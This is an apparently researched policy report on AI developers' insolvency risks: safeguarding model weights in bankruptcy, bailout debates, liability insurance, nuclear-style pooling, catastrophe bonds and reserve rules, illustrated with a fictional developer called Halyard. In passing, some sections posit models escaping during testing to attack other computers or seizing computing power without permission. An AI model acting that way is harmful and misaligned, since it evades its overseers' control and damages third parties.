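Many customers would have little right to keep the service running. A business that licensed a copy of the software can often keep using it after the seller goes bankrupt, but one that only connects to a model on Halyard's servers may lack that right. If Halyard closed, a hospital relying on the model would have to find a replacement and seek its money back alongside the other creditors.

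State safety laws offer some protection. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and follow a safety plan that covers securing unreleased weights, and a company operating in bankruptcy must still obey state law. But SB 53 defines a developer as a company that trains models, so it might not cover a company that only bought the weights. In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon a site contaminated with toxic oil in violation of state laws protecting the public. That ruling would be more useful for AI if states set clear rules for storing weights.

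### The damage to suppliers and lenders

Bankruptcy lets a developer stop paying for computing, but its suppliers must still repay whatever they borrowed to provide it. Suppose Halyard's supplier had also invested $200 million in the company. It would lose the investment and half of the $1.8 billion it expected over the next three years. It would then recover about $184 million from the bankruptcy, leaving a loss of about $916 million. If it could not rent the chips to anyone else, the loss would rise to about $1.8 billion.

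So the outcome depends on why Halyard failed. If its customers had moved to a rival, the rival would need more chips and could rent Halyard's. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, many suppliers would have idle chips at once, and the companies rich enough to buy Halyard would face losses of their own.

*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), examines how these losses could spread. It describes 14 AI deals since 2023 in which companies provided funding in return for promises of future business. The deals exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If a company that received the money ran into trouble, its investors' expected revenue and the value of their shares could fall together, and the debt would become riskier.

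About $320 billion of that debt was associated with the companies receiving the investments, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. Some of it was off their balance sheets or guaranteed by investors. The article warns against adding the equity, debt and revenue figures together, because they measure different things.

The IMF has become more worried in the past year. In October 2025, its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that most of the boom had been funded with equity, so a fall in AI stocks would not necessarily spread to the financial system. Realtid's *IMF* cites his remark and reports that hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024. Investors are borrowing more too. In July 2026, the hedge fund Situational Awareness had to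 sell assets after losses on concentrated AI investments led lenders to demand more collateral.

The Bank of England has given similar warnings. Its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, and said that borrowing was paying for more of it. In July 2026 the Bank said that a sharp fall in AI shares could cut British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*.

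By November, the Bank was describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Milliken and Seers, 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). It expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. That is more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of investment-grade company bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

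The Bank also estimated hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This is not a forecast of losses, because the companies will get chips and buildings for much of the money and may never have to pay out on many of the guarantees.

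Smaller cloud companies already look weaker. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, has about $50 billion of debt. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites a Reuters report that the cost of insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default had reached about $1.3 million a year (1,314 basis points). He adds that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations. Horowitz is arguing against bailouts and chooses his figures to support that case, but an insurance price that high means lenders see a serious risk of default.

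Banks could lose money as well. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in the IMF's adverse scenario, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below regulatory capital limits, up from 18% a year earlier. The scenario covers a much wider shock than one developer's failure. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limits on banks' lending to AI and other risky sectors, and extra capital against those loans. The Bank of England instead proposed cutting British lenders' capital requirements by another 0.3 percentage points on the day of its November warning, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

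A crash would also make computing cheaper, so surviving developers and anyone who bought a failed rival's weights could rent idle chips for less. Commenters on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* expected AI companies to cut training quickly while cloud companies bore most of the loss. Developers with fixed computing contracts now have much less room to do that outside bankruptcy.

### The fight over a federal backstop

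In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could "backstop" investment in data centers. She said a federal guarantee could lower OpenAI's borrowing costs and let it take on more debt against its equity (Storyboard18). After widespread criticism, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*).

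David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. The United States had at least five major developers, he wrote, and "if one fails, others will take its place" (Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025)). Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centers and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025)). Other officials said that the government was not considering a backstop (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

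In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren still argued that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it. She pointed out that in October OpenAI had asked the government for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president support industries important to national security. OpenAI had also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centers.

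OpenAI's requests are in tension with Altman's statement about guarantees, though helping to build a data center is different from rescuing a company that can't pay its debts. Warren herself supports tax credits and loan guarantees for important industries, as long as taxpayers don't take the risk while executives and investors keep the gains.

Opposition to a rescue grew in late 2026. In October, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters drafted a resolution saying Congress should refuse extra money or special regulatory help to companies facing collapse because of trouble in the AI market, and should instead help the Americans harmed by that trouble (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*). They had not introduced it at the time. Horowitz opposes a rescue from the right, so the objection is not confined to one party.

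In November, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Former labor secretary Robert Reich said this made Huang and Nvidia "too big to fail", according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). Trump also raised the possibility of a government stake in Nvidia, Horowitz reports. Nvidia did not need a financial rescue, but lenders may reasonably conclude that the government would step in if a major AI company were about to fail, despite what Sacks said a year earlier.

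Governments can also help developers without giving them money. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call looser rules and protection from lawsuits a "covert bailout". Their examples include a White House request in November that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Their definition is broad, since many such policies would also help healthy companies, but limits on liability do shift some of the cost of accidents from developers to victims.

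### Should a government rescue a developer?

Security is a good reason to intervene. A short-term government loan could keep the security team working and the weights in one place while officials looked for a safe buyer. Other developers could replace a failed company's products, as Sacks rightly says, but they would have no duty to protect its weights.

Continuity of service is another reason, although it applies to fewer users. A hospital or military unit that had built a system around one model might need months to test a replacement. Most customers could switch to another model within weeks, which is consistent with Albergotti's (2025) argument in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* that no technology company is too big to fail in the way banks are.

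A rescue would also encourage developers to take more risk because someone else would bear part of the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Broadcom's guarantee already lowers the interest on some of the debt behind Anthropic's chip leases. Lenders who expected a federal rescue would likewise charge less interest, and developers could sign even larger computing contracts. If those contracts paid off, shareholders would keep the profit.

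A government can protect the weights by lending money only for security, monitoring and critical services, and letting investors and suppliers take their losses in bankruptcy. That would create much less moral hazard than saving the shareholders, but officials would need to know before the cash ran out where the weights were and whom to keep on the payroll.

### What a resolution plan would need

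If AI developers wrote resolution plans, as large banks do, each plan would need to name a custodian for the weights and set aside money to pay the custodian. It would list every copy of the weights, including those on cloud companies' servers, and who could access each one. It would also specify who may buy the weights and who can order their deletion. Lenders would have to accept these terms before making a loan, because deletion could destroy their collateral.

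Baker Donelson recommends that customers consider commercial escrow arrangements that release source code or weights to them if a supplier becomes insolvent. This protects customers who depend on an ordinary product, but with a frontier model it would distribute more copies just as the developer was losing control. A safety custodian should instead release the weights only to a buyer that has passed a security check.

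The plan should also name the essential security and monitoring staff and provide for bonuses if they stay until the handover. Halyard might need the following for a year. The costs are invented but plausible.

| Cost for 12 months | $ million |
|---|---|
| 40 security and monitoring staff | 20 |
| 20 staff to run a reduced service | 10 |
| Bonuses for staying | 10 |
| Secure storage and outside audits | 5 |
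| Computing for a tenth of normal use, kept for critical users | 20 |
| **Total** | **65** |

That is about 6% of what Halyard spends in a year, but more than a fifth of its December cash. Halyard would have to put the money in a separate trust while it was still healthy, because a court can sometimes reverse payments that a company makes once it is insolvent. Critical users' fees might cover part of the cost, but the plan shouldn't depend on customers who may be leaving.

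A developer should notify the government well before bankruptcy, perhaps when its runway falls below six months or a lender threatens to demand early repayment. Managers would resist a public announcement because it could drive away customers and staff, so early notice would probably have to be confidential. A plan that starts only when the developer files for bankruptcy could be too late, since Builder.ai lost most of its remaining cash when a single lender acted.

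Nuclear power plants offer a working model for setting the money aside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners to provide for the cost of dismantling a reactor, usually through a trust they can't spend on anything else. Owners normally report on the funding every two years and must notify the commission immediately if they file for bankruptcy. PG&E, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, went bankrupt in 2001 and 2019, and creditors couldn't take the money in its decommissioning trusts either time.

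A nuclear plant's owner also needs the commission's approval to transfer its license, so a bankruptcy judge can't simply give the plant to the highest bidder. No similar license controls who may own a frontier model's weights. A trust could pay guards to protect the weights for a year, but without a rule about buyers, an unsafe company could still buy them.

Keeping the weights secure should cost far less than dismantling a reactor, and it may not be necessary for as long, because today's most dangerous model could be ordinary in a few years. But a funding shortfall could be harder to fix. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that the commission's funding formula gave amounts well below detailed cost estimates for several reactors. An owner with too little in the trust can often wait for the trust's investments to grow before dismantling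 the reactor. If Halyard's fund ran out and someone copied the weights, adding money later would not bring them back.

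## Could a developer pay for a catastrophe it caused?

After its November share sale, Anthropic had enough cash to pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, though its suppliers might claim much of the money first. For a disaster on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, it could pay about 1.5% of the damage. No insurer sells cover for losses that large, and none of the schemes researchers have proposed would raise more than a small part of the money. Some could still make a disaster less likely by charging developers for risk before anyone gets hurt.

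### Why a company might refuse a worthwhile precaution

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used a mathematical model of accidents to show how this affects safety. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of an accident from p to q, and the accident would do harm worth H. The precaution is worth its cost to society if:

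c < (p − q) × H

A company that can lose at most W, where W is less than H, has a different test:

c < (p − q) × W

Suppose Halyard, a fictional developer, could cause an accident that costs the public $10 billion. A $20 million security upgrade would cut the chance of the accident this year from 2% to 1%, preventing an average of $100 million of harm, five times the upgrade's cost. But Halyard's owners have only $400 million of equity to lose, so they refuse the upgrade because it would save them an average of only $4 million.

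| The most Halyard's owners can lose | Average saving to them from the upgrade | Do they buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $4 million | No |
| $1 billion | $10 million | No |
| $2 billion | $20 million | Break-even |
| $5 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| $50 billion | $100 million | Yes |

Halyard's owners would buy the upgrade once they had more than $2 billion at stake. More capital would still affect their decisions about more expensive precautions. For example, owners with $5 billion at stake would refuse an $80 million upgrade with the same effect, even though it is also worth its cost to society. Above $10 billion, more capital makes no difference, because Halyard already expects to pay for all the harm.

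Extra capital also doesn't encourage precautions if victims rarely win in court. If they could prove their case only one time in ten, the upgrade would save Halyard at most $10 million on average, and its owners would refuse it no matter how much capital the company had.

These figures assume strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If a court would find Halyard negligent for skipping the upgrade, buying the upgrade would remove the whole 2% risk of having to pay, and owners with just over $1 billion at stake would buy it. But Trout points out that courts tend to judge a company's care by the best practices in its industry, so a court may not fault Halyard for skipping a precaution that no developer takes.

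### How far would the cash go?

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. He compares the possible damage with the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion.

| | Funds, $ billion | Share of a $125 billion harm | Share of a $16 trillion harm |
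|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI (mid-2026) | 94 | 75% | 0.6% |
| Anthropic, after the share sale | 237 | 190% | 1.5% |
| All US property and casualty insurers | 1,100 | 880% | 7% |

The last row is Trout's estimate of the capital American insurers have available for this kind of business. That capital also has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published the $16 trillion estimate in 2020. About half is lost economic output, and the rest is a value placed on deaths and ill health. A court would probably award much less. American courts often reject claims for purely financial losses from people who suffered no injury or property damage, so a restaurant that lost its customers in a lockdown might get nothing. With a smaller award, a developer could pay a larger share of what it legally owed, but it would also have less reason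 to prevent losses it wasn't liable for.

Trout considered whether the developers could pay a much smaller bill of $20 billion. Using figures from 2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, but many smaller developers probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, because its investors might either put in more money or pull out. He thought xAI was safer because Elon Musk backs it, although limited liability means Musk would not have to pay its debts. Anthropic then had revenue of about $2 billion a year, and Trout thought it might survive by raising more money. Anthropic now has almost 12 times the $20 billion.

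Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the main problem at the largest developers, while Friedman thinks it is. They disagree mainly because they have different disasters in mind. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that insurers could cover for one company, not because he expected the harm to be that size. If the harm were $16 trillion, every developer would be judgment-proof, even those owned by the world's richest companies.

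### Who else would claim the money?

A large cash balance doesn't guarantee that victims get paid. Suppose a court orders Anthropic to pay $125 billion for an accident, its customers leave, and it goes bankrupt with $237 billion in the bank. Its suppliers claim half of the $900.9 billion it had promised them. If no creditor has collateral, each gets about 41 cents per dollar owed. The victims receive roughly $51 billion, although Anthropic had nearly twice what it owed them.

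A developer can protect money set aside for a catastrophe's victims from its other creditors by putting it in a trust, like those that pay for dismantling nuclear reactors. It has to do this while it is still solvent, and it can't borrow against the money afterwards.

Congress could instead change bankruptcy law so that accident victims are paid before lenders and suppliers. In the example, the victims would receive the full $125 billion. Lenders would have a reason to check a developer's safety before lending, but they would also charge more interest. A developer with higher interest payments has less to lose in an accident, so it might take less care.

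### Requiring a minimum level of assets

The simplest remedy is to ban companies from training frontier models unless they have enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. A $2 billion minimum would be enough to make Halyard's security upgrade pay for itself.

Halyard could not meet that minimum, because it would have to raise $1.6 billion and investors value the whole company at about $1 billion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, identifies the main drawback of such a minimum. It can make companies more careful, but it can also exclude companies with few assets whose work would have done more good than harm. In AI, it would leave frontier development to a handful of very rich developers, which would meet the requirement without changing anything.

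Shavell assumed that care makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied the case where care makes the accident smaller, and found that it can be best to ban judgment-proof parties altogether. A developer can take both kinds of care. Better security makes theft of a model less likely, and good monitoring lets staff shut down a misbehaving model before it does much damage. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle how strict the minimum should be.

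A company can also avoid a minimum by moving its riskiest work into a small subsidiary, so the rule would have to count the assets of the whole group and make the parent company liable.

Trout doubts that leaders such as Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover an accident, because they are competing for a far larger prize. Anthropic has since gone well past $80 billion and has kept releasing models at a rapid pace. This doesn't prove Trout right, since Anthropic might have been less careful with less money.

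### Requiring insurance

Compulsory liability insurance makes a developer pay for risk every year instead of only after a disaster. Suppose Halyard had to insure itself for the full $10 billion. With a 2% chance of an accident, the insurer would charge at least $200 million a year. The $20 million security upgrade would cut that premium to $100 million, so Halyard's owners would buy the upgrade even though they have only $400 million to lose.

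That works only if the insurer can tell whether Halyard has installed the upgrade. If it can't, it charges $200 million either way. Halyard then has even less reason to be careful than before, because the insurer pays for the accident and the owners no longer save even the $4 million. Shavell's 2005 paper likewise concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and weakens it when they can't.

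An insurer can easily check whether a building has sprinklers, but assessing a frontier model is much harder, because even the developer may not know whether its tests reveal how the model will behave. The insurer could still check some precautions, including whether access to the weights is restricted and whether anyone watches the monitoring alerts.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that these rules work. Trout cites a 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower of a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to buy a form of insurance, making it harder for them to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small producers caused less environmental damage afterwards and also produced less. Most large producers were little affected, presumably because they could already pay for their own accidents. The richest AI developers may be in the same position for moderate harms.

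### When insurers make companies safer

Any insurance tempts a company to be careless, since someone else will pay for its accidents. Insurers can counter this by inspecting the company, charging it more if it is risky, making it pay the first part of any loss, requiring certain precautions before covering it, or funding safety research. In a December 2025 paper, Trout argues that insurance makes a company safer on balance only if these measures outweigh the temptation, and if something was already making the company too careless before it was insured.

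He expects insurers to help least with small, frequent accidents that hurt customers, because customers already punish companies for those. For example, a developer has a strong commercial reason to stop its chatbot from inventing facts. Insurers can help more with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, such as a model escaping during testing and attacking other companies' computers.

The kind of insurer also matters. Trout finds that the best records mostly belong to mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. The members pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other and share what they learn. Specialists can also do well. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout expects the most carelessness where a fund charges everyone the same rate, as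 the US fund for oil spills does by collecting a fixed tax on each barrel.

A single insurer for the whole industry has more reason to pay for safety research, since no competitor can copy the results and undercut its prices. But Trout warns that under negligence law, this insurer could reduce its costs by keeping the industry's normal standards low, because courts judge each developer by what the industry normally does. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

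Trout also examines how well insurers have priced rare disasters. In 2001, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, and the September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They priced the risk of nuclear accidents much more accurately. According to a 1981 study, their prices implied one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was closer.

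Trout concludes from these cases and two others, on cyberattacks and pandemics, that insurers can price a known danger even with few past losses to go on, but fail badly with dangers they have not thought of. That is encouraging for AI, whose dangers people discuss constantly. But there are only four cases, and nuclear and cyber insurers cap their payouts, so they have never had to price the worst outcomes.

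He concludes that insurance could do a lot of good in frontier AI, but only if the government designs the requirement carefully. Developers are racing each other, and much of the benefit of their safety research would go to competitors. They also share a reputation that one disaster could ruin, and young companies with optimistic founders tend to underestimate danger. A mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, could pay for research that helps all its members and refuse to cover any that neglected safety.

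| | The design Trout warns against | The design he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it? | Many developers and companies that use AI | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| What does it cover? | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks |
| How much cover? | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Can the insurer exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| Can a developer own its insurer? | Yes | Only jointly with other developers |

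The last row matters because large companies often insure themselves through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive has no independent reason to challenge the parent's decisions.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.5% or less. He expects the market to fail for policies much larger than $500 million, so the government would have to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer or force insurers to share the risk. Even at 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which is about one day of Anthropic's revenue.

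Two billion dollars would pay for less than 2% of the damage from another Katrina. Trout's scheme would therefore do little for the victims of a large disaster, and its value depends almost entirely on whether the insurer makes developers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can judge the technology of individual AI companies. Trout admits the difficulty but replies that insurers could at least charge more to developers that deploy their models more widely, which would discourage them from expanding too fast. But an unusually careful developer would then save little on its premium.

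### What insurers were selling in 2026

Many insurers removed AI coverage from their ordinary policies in 2026. By midyear, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. These policies cover businesses of all kinds, so the exclusions affect companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

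The effect of an exclusion can depend heavily on its wording. An exclusion of claims "for" a certain AI-related loss is fairly narrow. One that applies to any claim "arising out of" AI-generated output might let the insurer refuse to pay even if AI played only a small part in the accident. If a policy doesn't mention AI, a court may decide that it covers the loss.

Insurers also sell new policies specifically for AI, but Bloomberg Law finds gaps in them. Some cover only a model that the customer has listed in advance and used for its stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could include every frontier model. Policies of all kinds usually exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, as Trout points out, so they don't cover several of the disasters people fear most from AI.

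OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a Financial Times report. The company was considering insuring itself with some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Anthropic was already using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, about five times OpenAI's cover. Money set aside this way protects victims only if the company can't spend it on anything else.

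Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to provide enough cover for a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It also says it may be unable to insure some AI-related liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. The current state of the insurance market supports these warnings.

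### How nuclear operators share the bill

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Utilities would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not offer enough. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy private insurance and promised government money for larger losses. In 1975 Congress began replacing that promise with payments from the operators themselves.

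The scheme now has two layers. The operator of each plant buys $500 million of insurance from American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, whichever plant had the accident. With about 95 reactors, that comes to $15 billion. The operators can also owe a 5% surcharge for legal costs, which brings the two layers to about $16 billion.

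Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, and they pay no more than about $25 million per reactor each year. Victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years to receive all of the money. The operators' liability ends when the two layers run out, and Congress then decides whether to provide more. The second layer has never been needed. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American nuclear plant, cost insurers about $71 million.

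Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the risk of damage above it. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster, including cleanup, at 21.5 trillion yen (about $190 billion), roughly 12 times what the American scheme could pay.

AI has far fewer companies than nuclear power to share the cost. If five developers each contributed $158 million, they would raise $790 million. To match the nuclear operators' $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but Halyard could not. Nuclear insurers can also rely on a federal regulator to license and inspect every reactor, while frontier models have no comparable regulator.

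### Making competitors pay what is left

Friedman proposes making other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one can't, which he calls shared residual liability. Suppose a developer causes $10 billion of harm and can pay only $1 billion. Its competitors would split the other $9 billion according to how risky each is. If a formula assigned three competitors 50%, 30% and 20% of their combined risk, they would pay $4.5 billion, $2.7 billion and $1.8 billion.

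The formula might use a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman bases the scheme on the state funds that charge other insurers to pay an insolvent insurer's customers. He hopes developers would watch each other more closely, share safety tools and agree on common standards if they had to pay for each other's disasters. Congress might need to exempt those agreements from competition law.

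One objection is that a developer could take more risks if its competitors paid for part of the damage. Friedman answers that competitors would pay only after the developer had spent everything it had. Its owners would then lose as much as they do under present law, and the AI industry would bear the remaining cost instead of the victims. He would consider exceptions, for example if bankruptcy would transfer a dangerous model to a less careful owner.

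It is less clear that developers could watch each other. They guard their methods closely, and Friedman's formula measures a developer's size more than its caution. A large developer might also find it easier to push small competitors out than to make them safer. The scheme would collect money at a bad time, since one company's disaster would probably hurt sales and share prices across the industry. Even if five developers each had as much cash as Anthropic and gave up all of it, they would cover only about 7% of a $16 trillion loss.

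### Borrowing from investors in advance

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly fee. They get their money back at the end of the bond's term unless a disaster happens first, in which case the money goes to the victims.

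The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year, and that they would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise about $350 million to $500 million. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Developers with better scores from independent safety assessors would pay lower fees.

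One advantage of these bonds over a reserve is that the money exists before the accident and belongs to a separate company, so the developer can't spend it and its creditors can't claim it. But $500 million would cover only 0.4% of the damage from a hurricane as destructive as Katrina.

The bonds also need a precise definition of a disaster. Victims could wait years if the bonds pay only after a court decision. A measurable trigger, such as a model taking over a certain amount of computing power without permission, could bring faster payment but miss a disaster that nobody had thought to define. Investors might also dislike losing money on the bonds just as their technology shares fell, which isn't usually a problem with hurricane bonds.

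AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds didn't sell, that would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers assume. It might be, but investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the risk or didn't trust the definition of a disaster.

### Punishing near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make developers pay for risking catastrophes too costly for any company to cover. If a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked such a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss.

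Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $16 trillion of harm, which averages $1.6 billion a year. It also has a 1-in-50 chance of causing a minor accident of the same kind, with $20 million of damage. To make the developer expect to pay the full $1.6 billion, a court would have to add $80 billion to the damages for the minor accident:

$1.6 billion ÷ (1/50) = $80 billion

The developer would then have a reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe even though it could never pay for one. But $80 billion in punitive damages would be 4,000 times the actual loss. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual loss would rarely be constitutional, which would limit the award here to less than $200 million. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness, a condition that Weil would drop.

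The calculation depends on two probabilities that nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the right penalty would be $8 billion. Most developers couldn't pay $80 billion either, so the largest penalties would have the same judgment-proof problem. A developer facing such a penalty would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses, including harmless ones that outsiders might never discover.

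### When nobody is left to compensate

If AI killed everyone, no one would be left to receive compensation or to order a developer to pay it. Many researchers take this possibility seriously. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, which Friedman cites, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event.

A larger reserve would not make a developer more careful about extinction, because its owners would lose everything whether the company had $1 million or $1 trillion. They have a strong personal reason to avoid extinction, but it is based only on their own losses. An owner willing to accept a small risk of dying in exchange for great wealth or influence would also be imposing that risk on eight billion other people.

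Trout agrees that private insurers can't cover extinction. He expects that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of extinction, which is plausible for some dangers, such as stolen weights. He has also proposed that the government charge developers a yearly premium for disasters too large to insure and spend the money on safety. This would in effect be a tax on risk. A developer with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing $100 trillion of harm would pay $1 billion a year, but only $100 million if the government estimated the chance at 1 in a million.

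## What would a solvency rule for AI developers require, and would it help?

The simplest solvency rule would require a frontier developer to keep six months of operating costs in liquid assets. Anthropic has almost seven times that amount, so the rule would change little for it today. If Anthropic stopped growing, it would fall to the required minimum about a year before its cash ran out. The rule would force financially weaker developers to raise money, but it would not make any developer test its models more carefully. None of the main AI laws in California, New York or the European Union contains such a rule.

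### What existing AI laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither requires them to hold capital, keep a cash reserve or plan for their own closure. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require developers to hold reserves either. The European Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $138 million. The act requires the private bodies that inspect certain high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, but not the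 developers.

Two other American measures concern safety practices. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified them. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Its reported terms cover internal controls, outside auditors and board committees.

In July 2026, Mehta compared six parts of the Basel III bank rules with existing AI governance and found no full equivalent of capital buffers. The closest equivalent of a bank's living will was the promise in early company policies to pause, which Anthropic has since weakened. Mehta's comparison does not cover Illinois' SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act, so it does not show whether either has a financial requirement. The closest precedent for a reserve may be Anthropic's promise to budget for a pause, which was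 in place from 2023 to 2024 and did not specify an amount.

### A reserve based on token revenue

In 2026, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI proposed a reserve set as a percentage of a developer's token revenue, the money customers pay for the text a model reads and writes. The percentage would depend on how risky the developer's models are.

| Type of model | Evidence of safety | Reserve, % of token revenue |
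|---|---|---|
| Specialized, with limited uses | Formal proofs cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| General frontier model | Passes standard tests and outside attacks; some formal proofs | 5–10% |
| Highly capable and autonomous | Nobody can verify its reasoning | 20–35% or more |

The trader compares AI developers to bank trading desks before 2008, when risk managers had little power over traders. He argues that safety researchers are in a similar position because their employer pays them partly in its shares. A reserve would lower the return on shareholders' money, so investors would value a developer more highly if it could move its models into a safer category.

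Halyard, the invented developer, has revenue of $800 million a year, so it would need a reserve of $280 million at a 35% rate and $80 million at 10%. Suppose its investors want a return of 15% and the reserve earns 4% in government bonds. Moving from 35% to 10% would free $200 million and save investors about $22 million a year, just enough to cover a $20 million safety upgrade. If Halyard had started at 20%, the saving would be only about $9 million a year, and the upgrade wouldn't pay for itself.

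Models would be hard to categorize. Anthropic could argue that outside testing puts Claude in the middle category, while a regulator could put it in the top one because it works autonomously and nobody can prove that most of its answers are correct. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the possible reserves range from $3.4 billion to $23.7 billion. If every frontier model were in the top category, the rule would give developers little reason to make their models safer.

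Token revenue also misses some of the most dangerous situations. A developer earns no token revenue from a powerful model that it gives away or uses only for its own research. The trader expects the reserve to grow faster than revenue as models become more capable, but it can do so only if a model moves into a higher category or the regulator raises the rate.

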